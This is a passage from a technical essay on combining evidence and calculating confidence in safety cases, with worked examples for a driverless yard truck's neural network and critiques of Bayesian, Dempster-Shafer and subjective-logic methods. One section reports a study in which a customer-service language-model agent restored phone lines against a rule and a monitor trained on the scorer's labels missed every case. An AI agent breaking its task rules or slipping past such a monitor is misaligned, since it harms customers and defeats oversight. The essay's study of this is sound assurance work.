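Some measures of weight also depend on what the assessor believed beforehand. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists one named after Keynes, the logarithm of the ratio of new confidence to old. By the paper's formula, the test multiplies a starting confidence of 50% by 1.87 but one of 90% by only 1.10, although its likelihood ratio is 14.8 in both cases.

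The weight of a test also depends on the oracle, which judges whether the program's output is correct. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, correct programs pass the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect ones 33.07% of the time, a ratio of only about 3, because the oracle is often wrong. If the team tests only after checking that the specification is suitable for deriving tests, the pass rates are 99.45% and 13.33%, a ratio of about 7.5. The check more than doubles the weight of the test results without examining the program.

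The probabilities behind this example are invented. The printed table lists a 30% chance that a bad oracle passes an incorrect program, but the results require a chance of about 86%. With 30%, the two ratios would be about 7 and 13, so the check would still help by a similar factor.

### Multiplying doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of combining two argument legs to support the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the legs are independent, static analysis removes 90% of the 5% doubt that testing leaves, so 0.5% remains.

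If nobody knows how the legs depend on each other, the combined confidence $c$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(c_A, c_B) \;\leq\; c \;\leq\; \min(1,\; c_A + c_B).$$

Two pieces of evidence that each give 49% confidence in a safety claim give 74% together if they are independent. If they are not, the combined confidence could be anything from 49% to 98%. It is lowest when one piece removes only doubts that the other has already removed, and highest when they remove entirely different doubts. For pieces that give 95% and 90% confidence, the remaining doubt could be as high as 5%, ten times the 0.5% expected if they were independent.

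Multiplying doubts can also count the assessor's starting confidence twice. Suppose the assessor was 90% confident before seeing any evidence. Static analysis that leaves the confidence at 90% has then added nothing, so the two legs together justify 95% and not 99.5%. The calculation with odds avoids this mistake. If $o_0$ is the starting odds and $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the odds after each leg alone, the combined odds are

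$$o = \frac{o_A \, o_B}{o_0},$$

as long as the two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Here that gives 19 × 9 / 9, or 19 to 1. From a starting confidence of 50%, it gives 171 to 1, or 99.4%, which is close to the product of doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for doubt about independence by multiplying the result by the assessor's confidence that the legs are diverse enough. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. This is very cautious because it gives neither leg any credit if they turn out to be dependent. An assessor who falls back on the 95% in that case would arrive at about 99%.

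### False assumptions

Legs often depend on each other because their assumptions can fail together. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider a testing leg that leaves a doubt of $\alpha$ even if its assumptions are true, for example that the test demands follow the operational profile. If the assumptions are false with probability $p_A$, and the claim might then be false too, the doubt can be as high as

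$$\alpha(1 - p_A) + p_A.$$

With both values at 10%, the doubt is 19%. More tests reduce $\alpha$, but the doubt can't fall below the 10% that comes from the assumptions.

A second leg proves that the program has no faults, assuming that its specification is right. If that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the proof leaves a doubt of 10%. With both legs, the doubt depends on the probability $r$ that both sets of assumptions are false:

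$$\alpha(p_B - r) + r.$$

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from both legs |
|---|---|
| 0% (never false together) | 99.0% |
| 1% (independent) | 98.1% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 90.0% |

In the last row, the tests add nothing to the 90% that the proof gives on its own. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are independent in practice. If a team discovers that its tests don't represent real use, it has reason to suspect that it misunderstood the system in other ways too, and may have written the wrong specification.

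People who work independently can still make correlated errors. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light over more than a century. The physicists belonged to a worldwide community whose members checked each other's work, yet they were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements.

### A testing leg and a verification leg

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled such a pair of legs, testing and verification, in more detail. In their model, a program passes $n$ tests without a recorded failure, and a team verifies it against its specification. The claim is that the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 1,000. The test oracle and the specification may each be right or wrong, and this affects how likely the program is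 to pass.

| | Perfect program | Program with pfd $x$ above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests, oracle right | Always | With probability $(1-x)^n$ |
| Passes all tests, oracle wrong | Always | Always |
| Passes verification, specification right | 90% | 10% |
| Passes verification, specification wrong | Always | Always |

In one setting, the expert believes that the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right. The program has a 50% chance of being perfect if its specification is right and a 20% chance if its specification is wrong. Imperfect programs have an average probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. Before any evidence, the expert's doubt about the claim is about 21%.

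The next table shows the doubt after 4,602 tests without failure, a successful verification, or both. The middle row matches the published figures of 0.12, 0.074 and 0.062, and the other rows use the same formula.

| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both legs | Product of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
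| 10% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| 20% (always wrong together) | 12.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 1.1% |

In the middle row, multiplication understates the doubt by a factor of almost seven. Much of this error comes from counting the starting confidence twice. Calculating with odds avoids that and gives 4.2%. The rest of the error arises because the two results would not be independent even if the assessor knew whether the claim was true.

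About 94% of the remaining doubt comes from the case in which the specification and the oracle are both wrong. Neither leg can detect a bad program in that case, so more tests would not help. Even an unlimited number would leave the doubt at about 6.5%, slightly higher than after 4,602 tests. Checking the specification and the oracle would be a better use of the money.

Littlewood and Wright also give a more encouraging example, in which each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12% and the two together leave 4.5%. They describe errors in the specification and the oracle as positively associated, but their printed probabilities make the association negative. Both are wrong with a probability of 10%. If the errors were independent, that probability would be 17.5%, and the model would give a combined doubt of about 6.9%. The large reduction in doubt therefore depends partly on legs that tend to go wrong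 on different occasions, which a team would have to arrange deliberately.

### When good news lowers confidence

In the last row of the table, a successful verification raises the doubt from 8.8% to 10.4%. With these beliefs, a successful verification raises the doubt whenever there is more than about a 14% chance that the specification and the oracle are both wrong.

A pass is evidence against the claim because, after the tests, bad programs are more likely than good ones to pass verification. If the oracle is right, the tests have already ruled out most of the bad programs. Nearly all the bad programs that remain come with a wrong specification, so they always pass. Many good programs don't pass, because a program with a pfd of 1 in 100,000 meets the claim but isn't perfect, and has only a 10% chance of passing. Overall, 83% of the good programs and 99.6% of the bad ones pass, so the likelihood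 ratio is below 1.

The effect can be much larger. In another example from Littlewood and Wright, the expert starts with 80% confidence. Verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96%, but the two together give only 96.7%. This expert believes that only about 1% of programs are perfect and that verification against a correct specification almost never passes an imperfect one. A pass is unlikely if the specification is correct but certain if it is wrong, so it raises the chance of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%.

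This contradicts the earlier lower bound, under which two legs are never worse than the better one alone. The bound assumes that each leg only removes doubts, but in this model a result from one leg can also create doubt about the assumptions both legs share.

The effect may be an artefact of the model, because some of the assumptions favour it. Under these assumptions, a wrong specification lets every program through, however bad, and a wrong oracle never records a failure. In the extreme example, the expert also gives a lot of weight to programs that fail on almost every demand. Littlewood and Wright concede that such beliefs may be unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs when real experts assess real systems.

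The effect also has limits within the model. Their searches found no case in which failure-free tests lowered the confidence that a supportive verification had produced. Failure-free tests can never lower confidence that a program is perfect, because a perfect program passes every test.

A much simpler model produces a similar effect, however. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses at a police line-up. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for example because the other participants don't fit the description, and each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, and no number of unanimous witnesses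 raises it to 95%. With ten, it falls to about 59%, because ten witnesses are more likely to agree in a biased line-up than in a fair one.

Gunn and colleagues also show that if witnesses at a biased line-up are still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, the probability of guilt falls at first but eventually rises again towards certainty. The loss of confidence is therefore permanent only if the flaw makes the evidence completely uninformative, though a lesser flaw can still cause a temporary loss.

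The mechanism is real, although the particular numbers are artefacts. A favourable result lowers confidence in a claim whenever, given the earlier evidence, the result is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. How often this happens with real systems is unknown, because it depends on what experts believe about oracles and specifications, which few safety cases would record. The sensible response is to examine the specification. Leaving the verification out of the safety case wouldn't help, since the assessor would still know that the program had passed.

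### Shared causes of error in evidence about a neural network

For a network, labelled images and labelling guides take over much of the role of the specification and the oracle, so one mistake in them can affect several kinds of evidence. The table lists four such shared causes for the truck.

| Shared cause | Evidence it can affect | How to detect it | How to make the legs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
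| One dataset | Test results; robustness proofs around the same images | Look in the yard's logs for scenes unlike any in the dataset | A separate team collects the test images, in another season |
| One labelling team | Training; test results; scores for shadow-mode recordings | Place a dummy at known positions and count how often the labellers overlook it | Score one leg with surveyed positions instead of labels |
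| One simulator | Training on simulated images; simulated failure rates | Stage a sample of the simulated scenes in the yard | Search for failures in the simulator, but estimate their rate in the yard |
| One definition of an obstacle | Every leg, including proofs | Compare the definition with accident reports and with what yard workers have seen | Safety engineers write one leg's requirements from the hazards, without seeing the labelling guide |

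A wrong definition is the hardest shared weakness to find, because all the pieces of evidence can agree and still be wrong, as with the labelling guide that omitted people who crouch. Someone therefore has to check the definition against the real world.

A small chance of a shared defect can greatly reduce the weight of evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the truck's labelling guide hides every dangerous failure, so any network would pass. The likelihood ratio for 2,995 failure-free demands then falls from 14.8 to 7.7. The owner can pay for another 2,995 demands, and must choose how to score them.

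| Evidence, all without recorded failures | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 demands | 7.7 | 89% |
| 5,990 demands, same guide | 10.9 | 92% |
| 5,990 demands, half scored with a separate method | 60 | 98% |

The last row assumes that the separate method also has a 5% chance of hiding every failure, independently of the guide. The two methods are equally unreliable, so the whole advantage comes from their independence. With the same guide throughout, the ratio never rises above about 11, however many demands the truck handles.

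*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* makes the related point that a second piece of evidence adds more weight the more surprising or diverse it is relative to the first. By that measure, a second score from the same labelling guide adds little, because the first score made it predictable. But a very surprising result can also lower confidence. The successful verification in the extreme example did so because a wrong specification explained it better.

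### Detecting dependence from results

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) provides figures that show how dependence can appear in data, although they come from language-model agents rather than vision networks. The paper compares several ways of finding failures in 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent. The benchmark's own scorer failed 231 runs, and a monitor that looks for early signs of failure flagged 183. The two methods flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with about 93 expected if they were independent.

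The monitor's agreement with the scorer isn't independent confirmation, because the monitor was trained on the scorer's labels. Huang calls sources that share labels "one witness rather than two". The agent was not supposed to restore a phone line after seeing that the line's contract had ended, but it did so in 30 runs, and the scorer counted 22 of these as successes. The monitor caught none of the 30 when trained on the scorer's labels, but caught 22 of them when trained on labels for this rule. In the second case, 42 of its 64 alarms were false. The monitoring technique was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the labels.

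Two programs can share a weakness in the same way. Huang had a second program written to check the agent against 20 rules, and its results matched the first program's on every rule in every run. Both programs used the same interpretation of the rules, so the match is good evidence that the code is right but no evidence that the interpretation is.

Comparing what two methods miss is a more useful test for a shared weakness than comparing what they find, because two accurate methods would both find most real failures even if they shared no weakness. This test requires cases where the right answer is known. Suppose the truck's team places a dummy in 1,000 scenes. The labellers miss it in 40, and a laser scanner that serves as a second oracle misses it in 50. If their errors were independent, both would miss it in about two scenes. If both miss it in 20, the laser catches only half of what the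 labellers miss, instead of the 95% its average performance suggests. The team can use this 50% rate in its calculations, but only for the kinds of scene it staged.

### The price of making legs differ

A team can try to choose legs whose assumptions are less likely to fail together than if they were independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood call this forced diversity, a term from the design of redundant systems. They think it might work better for arguments than for systems, because engineers may understand the weaknesses of an argument more clearly. But keeping the legs diverse means giving up some of the assumptions that made each one efficient, so each needs more evidence to reach the same confidence.

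For the truck, surveyed dummy positions don't depend on the labelling guide, but staging a demand takes much longer than labelling a photograph, and a dummy doesn't move like a person. A team that can stage only a few hundred demands should do so where the guide is most likely to be wrong, such as among the trailers. They can't replace the random sample, but they can reduce the 5% doubt that limits its weight.

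Legs that differ may also cover different conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering such mismatches, dependence and common causes of failure. If the truck's tests cover dry weather by day and night, and its field log covers all weather but only by day, both legs cover only dry days. The owner has only the log for rainy days, only the tests for dry nights, and no evidence from either for rainy nights.

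## Carrying confidence through a whole safety case: methods of calculation and the case against them

Most claims in a safety case are about different things, so an assessor can't combine them like two legs supporting the same claim. The yard truck's owner needs to know that the network detects people in clear view, in rain or at dusk, and when they crouch between trailers. Strong evidence about one condition is little help with the others. Someone has to turn the separate confidences into one figure for the top claim, or decide that a single figure isn't worth having.

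### Weighting hazards and conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted sum for claims that each cover a separate part of the risk. In their example, a system faces two hazards. They split the claim into three parts: hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone, and everything else, including both hazards at once. The parts carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the assessor has 90%, 95% and 80% confidence in them:

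$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 90.5\%.$$

The assessor is also only 99% confident that the three parts cover everything without overlapping. Multiplying by this gives 89.6%.

The 90.5% is the probability that the claim holds in one situation drawn at random according to the weights. The probability that all three parts of the claim are true is lower. It can't be higher than 80%, the lowest of the three confidences, and it is 68.4% if the parts are independent. An owner who needs every hazard under control should ask for this lower probability.

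The choice of weights also matters. The table uses invented confidences for the truck, and its last column weights each kind of demand by its share of the expected misses in the first table for the yard.

| Kind of demand | Confidence that the network is good enough | Share of demands | Share of expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or object in clear view | 99% | 90% | 32% |
| The same, in rain or at dusk | 95% | 9% | 32% |
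| Person crouching, half hidden by a trailer | 60% | 1% | 36% |
| Weighted confidence | | 98% | 84% |

A reader would not learn about the 60% from either total, and the owner can be at most 60% confident that the network is good enough in all three conditions.

A weighted sum is one of several rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the result depends on choosing the right one. They start with three subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

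| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must hold, each building on the one before | Multiply conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each covers its own share of the risk (50%, 30%, 20%) | Weighted sum | 86.5% |
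| All support the same claim, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| All support the same claim, independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the first two rules for general use, because the rules give very low confidence in the top claim of any large case. For example, a hundred independent subclaims with 99% confidence each would give 37% confidence in the top claim. But 37% is the right answer if the top claim requires all hundred to be true.

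### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow shows that one statement affects the probability of another. Someone has to supply a probability for every node without incoming arrows and, for every other node, a table with one probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Bloomfield and Rushby's model of software testing has four nodes (specification, program, oracle and test result) and needs nine probabilities. A node with ten yes-or-no nodes pointing to it needs 1,024.

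Shortcuts reduce this number. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, describe one by Hobbs and Lloyd called noisy-AND, which needs one weight for each influence and one figure for everything left out. Suppose the truck's test score is trustworthy only if the images represent the yard (95% confidence) and the labels are right (90%). Even if both are true, there is a 2% chance that something else is wrong. Unrepresentative images alone would cut the chance of a trustworthy score by 80%, and wrong labels alone by 50%. The result is

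$$0.98 \times (0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.2) \times (0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.5) = 89.4\%.$$

This assumes that the two problems arise independently. If the images are unrepresentative only when the labels are also wrong, perhaps because one careless contractor supplied both, the result rises to 91.1%. The shared weakness helps slightly because both conditions have to hold, and there are fewer situations in which at least one fails if the failures coincide. A weakness shared by two legs of argument for the same claim would instead reduce confidence in that claim.

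A safety-case diagram doesn't show such dependences, so nobody can produce a useful Bayesian network from it automatically. Bloomfield and Rushby call building the network "a creative act" and criticise methods that copy the argument's structure, because these have the complexity of a Bayesian network without its main benefit.

The network is useful because an assessor can enter a finding anywhere in it and see how the rest changes. In the software example, a program that fails its tests still has a 59% chance of being correct. This is surprisingly high, and the assessor can trace it to the unreliable test oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the relationships in such a model more important than its invented values.

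### Dempster-Shafer theory

A confidence of 50% in a labelling contractor might mean that good and bad reports balance, or that there are no reports. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor leave some of the weight uncommitted. Suppose that after an audit the assessor assigns 0.6 to "the labels are sound" and 0.1 to "the labels are unsound", and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The belief that the labels are sound is then 0.6, and the plausibility, which is one minus the belief that they are unsound, is 0.9.

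A second source, a reference from another customer, gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other:

| | Reference: sound (0.5) | Reference: unsound (0.2) | Reference: uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: sound (0.6) | 0.30 sound | 0.12 conflict | 0.18 sound |
| Audit: unsound (0.1) | 0.05 conflict | 0.02 unsound | 0.03 unsound |
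| Audit: uncommitted (0.3) | 0.15 sound | 0.06 unsound | 0.09 uncommitted |

The rule discards the two conflicting entries, which add up to 0.17, and divides the rest by 0.83. This leaves 0.76 for sound, 0.13 for unsound and 0.11 uncommitted.

Discarding conflict can have absurd results, as Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example of two doctors diagnosing a patient. One doctor gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour. The other gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, so the rule discards the conflict and gives the tumour 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

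The example depends on each doctor ruling out the other's main diagnosis. If each moves one percentage point from their main diagnosis to "don't know", meningitis and concussion get 49% each and the tumour only 1.5%. Assessors should therefore almost always leave some belief uncommitted. They should also report how much conflict the rule discarded, which is 17% for the contractor and 99.99% for the doctors' original figures. When two reviewers of a safety case disagree that strongly, the disagreement matters more than any combined figure.

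Researchers have proposed many alternative rules. Bloomfield and Rushby take this variety as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory, and they don't use it. They accept that the theory may be plausible for weighing evidence but think it represents the logical steps between claims poorly.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang and used in CUBICS, is a close relative that works with counts. An opinion about a statement consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With $r$ successes, $s$ failures and a prior weight $W$, usually 2, these are

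$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

For 98 successes and 2 failures, belief is 98/102, or 0.961, and disbelief and uncertainty are each 2/102, or 0.020.

Such an opinion is easy to misread, because the 0.961 relates to the chance of success on the next demand, while a safety case usually needs a claim that this chance is high enough. A network with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 0.5% chance of failing twice or more in 100 demands. The record that gives a belief of 0.961 in the next success is therefore strong evidence against the owner's claim.

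In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) carry such opinions through an entire argument. Each link in the diagram gets its own operation: one for claims that must all hold, another for alternatives, and a third, called fusion, for several sources about the same claim. They also assign an opinion to each inference, so an assessor can be sure of the evidence but unsure what follows from it.

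In their example, every inference has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. Three pieces of evidence support a top goal through several intermediate goals, and another goal has no evidence yet.

| Evidence | Belief in top goal | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Perfect | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Even perfect evidence leaves an uncertainty of 0.14, because each inference adds a little. In the mixed case, one piece of evidence has a disbelief of 0.3, but very little of that disbelief reaches the top of the argument, because the argument treats that evidence as an alternative to something stronger. A reader who sees only the top row wouldn't know about the 0.3.

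Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their operations for combining claims, and the main form of fusion, assume independent evidence. They say that real cases often violate this assumption, for instance when several metrics come from the same dataset or the same AI model. If a team fuses two independent records of 98 successes and 2 failures, the counts add up and uncertainty falls from 0.020 to 0.010. If both records come from the same 100 images, the second adds no new evidence, but the formula still halves the uncertainty. Another form of fusion averages the counts and would leave the opinion unchanged, but the team would first have to notice that the images are the same.

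Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update an opinion while the system is running. Their example is a detector for traffic cones in a driving simulator. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. They then add some uncertainty for the quality of the dataset. In operation, a monitor checks ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the cones.

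Adding the counts alone would make the opinion very slow to react. Ten frames with two violations would lower the belief from 0.9558 to 0.9551. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. If the penalty moves a share equal to the disbelief for those ten frames, which is one sixth, the belief falls to about 0.80. They deliberately depart from Bayesian updating so that a violation has an immediate effect. The result works better as an alarm than as a probability, and an owner shouldn't compare it with a target such as 95%.

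The monitor's belief also keeps rising for a detector that misses 40% of the cones in every frame, because such a detector never causes a violation. Frames without cones count as successes. Herd and Heinemann assume that successive groups of frames are independent, which is rarely true of camera images, and leave correlation over time to future work.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

All these methods produce a number. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for evidence that the number is right for twelve methods and found very little. Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages. Most came with a single worked example.

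Only two of the methods had any empirical support. For one, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. The other was tested in an experiment in which 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same conclusion twice, their answers differed by between 0.6 and 1.0 points, depending on the kind of argument. The method's ratings differed from the students' by between 0.7 and 1.1 points. This similarity is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students to calibrate the method, and the students' ratings may have been wrong.

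Graydon and Holloway then changed the published examples slightly to see whether the results remained plausible. In one counterexample, they applied a Dempster-Shafer method to an argument with 21 hazards. With good evidence that every hazard had been dealt with, the method rated the support for the safety claim at 0.80. After they replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that it was probably still present, the rating fell only to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument.

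Next, they describe 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The rating drops to 0.08, and the method rejects the argument. A team could therefore get a rejected argument accepted by splitting its well-supported hazards into a larger number of separate ones.

In another counterexample, a Bayesian network includes the assessor's confidence that the hazard list is complete. Lowering that confidence from 99.9% to 0.1% reduces the calculated confidence that the system is safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

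Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples don't threaten their own method, because they calculate confidence only after the argument has passed a logical check. No assessor would accept as true a claim that a hazard is under control when the evidence points the other way, so the calculation would never start. They also multiply by the confidence that the hazard list is complete. In the second counterexample this gives 89.9% with a nearly certain list and about 0.1% with a nearly worthless one. (The low figure treats every system with an incomplete list as unsafe, so it is a cautious bound.)

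The reply deals with extreme cases but not moderate ones. Suppose an argument has 21 equally weighted subclaims, 20 at 95% confidence and one at 70%. An assessor might well accept the weaker claim as true, and the average is 93.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the numbers will draw attention to such a claim, but that happens only if someone reads the individual figures, because the weaker claim lowers the average only slightly.

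Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of how dividing hazards can change the average confidence. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived, since a real argument divides naturally and confidence in the smaller parts would change. A simpler answer is to weight by risk. If the first subclaim carries half the risk, each of its ten parts carries a twentieth, and the weighted average stays at 72.5% however many parts there are. Graydon and Holloway themselves note that all the published examples with weights for hazards used equal ones.

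A method that is wrong in odd cases may still be useful on average, but only a study could show that, so their broader objection remains. They suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results for the same argument, whether different sound arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems assigned higher confidence have fewer accidents. Until such evidence exists, they see no justification for relying on one of these methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

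### How much work the methods take

Graydon and Holloway also doubted that anyone could apply these methods to a full-sized argument. One method needs twelve network nodes and nine input probabilities for every step. Diemert and Weber, who believe theirs is the first paper on this question, estimated the effort for three methods, including Certus, which they developed. They based the size of the argument on six published safety cases, which had between 261 and 503 nodes.

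The table shows their estimates for about 350 nodes. For the typical case, they assume that software fills in sensible defaults for four out of five steps. They calculated the last column by assuming that each judgement about evidence takes five minutes.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, typical case | Hours, typical case | Hours spent judging evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 | 11 |
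| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 | 11 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 | 22 |

Assessors spend most of their time judging the evidence, whichever method they use. Dempster-Shafer takes about twice as long, mainly because the assessor must make two judgements about each item, whether to accept it and how sure they are. If an assessor could make both in the same five minutes, the total would be about 15 hours. Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition and describe the results as rough illustrations.

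Thirteen hours would be little time to spend on a driverless truck, but five minutes per item is enough only if someone has already examined the evidence. Checking whether test images leaked into the training data, or whether a labelling guide covers people who crouch, takes much longer, and an assessor has to do that work with or without a calculation.

### Checking the logic and looking for defeaters

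Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, put the qualitative work first. They require each step of the argument to be logically valid. If a step is only suggestive, either a subclaim is missing or the reasoning is wrong. For example, "the network detects people by day and by night" doesn't follow from tests at noon and at midnight. The argument needs a further claim about dusk, for which the team can then look for evidence.

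They also distinguish a measurement from what it is supposed to show. In their example, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes during the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended the engines, even though returning planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11), because many of the planes hit in the engines hadn't come back. The truck's log has the same weakness, since it contains only the misses that somebody noticed.

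After checking the logic, assessors search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument could be wrong. Three for the truck might be:

| Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The labelling guide leaves out people who crouch | Correct the guide, relabel the images, and stage demands with a crouching dummy |
| The team tested a different version of the network from the one on the truck | Compare the two files and repeat a sample of the tests on the truck |
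| Workers may start wearing dark rain jackets in autumn | Restrict the truck to dry days until there are enough images |

The team has to answer each defeater with evidence, change the system, or accept the remaining risk and explain why. Bloomfield and Rushby allow the team to accept small risks, but not an unlimited number of them. Ten minor warnings that a reviewer has judged by hand may be acceptable where a hundred would not be. The search for defeaters should continue until no credible new information would change the decision.

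An engineer can see what to do next from a list of defeaters, but not from a confidence of 84%. However, the assessors may not think of the defeater that matters, and the list doesn't show which of two open defeaters is worse. Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence applies here too, since a long list of answered defeaters could give as much false comfort as a precise number.

Some methods combine both approaches. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, criticises existing numerical methods for leaving out defeaters and for their subjectivity and false precision. His proposed method, Certus, uses phrases such as "very high belief" and can include defeaters. Its users can give a parent claim the lowest belief among its subclaims, so a weak claim about crouching people would limit belief in every claim above it. This can still overstate confidence, because three independent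 claims at 90% that must all hold have a joint probability of only 73%.

Expressing confidence in words also has problems. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, where decision makers had understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

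### What a decision maker can use

| Approach | What it offers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Shows which hazard or condition accounts for most of the remaining doubt | A weak part disappears in the total |
| Bayesian network | Shows how a shared cause or a new finding affects the claim | Guessed tables produce precise results |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence | The rule discards conflict between sources |
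| Subjective logic | Makes the same separation and updates it as data arrive | The same data may count twice |
| Logic check and defeaters | Gives specific objections, with an answer to each | Nobody may have raised the important objection |

Given the lack of validation, the safest use of the numbers is to compare options. In the truck example with weights based on expected misses, raising the confidence for rain and dusk from 95% to 99% would add about one percentage point to the total of 84%. Raising the confidence for crouching people from 60% to 90% would add almost eleven points. The inputs are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to change which improvement adds more. In other cases, if a small change in a guess reverses the order, the team knows which guess to investigate.

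Numbers also help an owner think about what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, where $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the confidence in the argument, $R_{\text{ok}}$ the risk if it is right, and $R_{\neg\text{ok}}$ the risk if it is wrong:

$$R = P_{\text{ok}} R_{\text{ok}} + (1 - P_{\text{ok}}) R_{\neg\text{ok}}.$$

Suppose the truck's argument supports a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the owner is 90% confident in the argument, and the pfd could be 1 in 20 if the argument is wrong. The expected pfd is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 5.9 in 1,000. Even if better test results reduced the first term to zero, the expected pfd would still be 5 in 1,000. Halving the doubt about the argument would reduce it to about 3.5 in 1,000, so the owner would gain more from an independent check of the labels than from another year of the same tests.

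## Published safety cases and the mix of evidence they rest on

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so outsiders seldom see how these cases combine different kinds of evidence. Three projects have published enough to examine: a research system that brakes for pedestrians, Waymo's driverless taxis, and a camera system that spots other aircraft for pilots.

### SMIRK: a complete case for a simulated car

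SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, images and whole safety case, including the 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. They claim that SMIRK's pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

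When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the car brakes unless a monitor blocks the braking. The monitor is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data.

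The veto is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. The project's hazard analysis rated ghost braking as less controllable than a missed pedestrian, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can't counteract unwanted braking.

The simulator had eight human figures. The team trained the network on three, used two for its own tests, and kept the other three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network led the verification.

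| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
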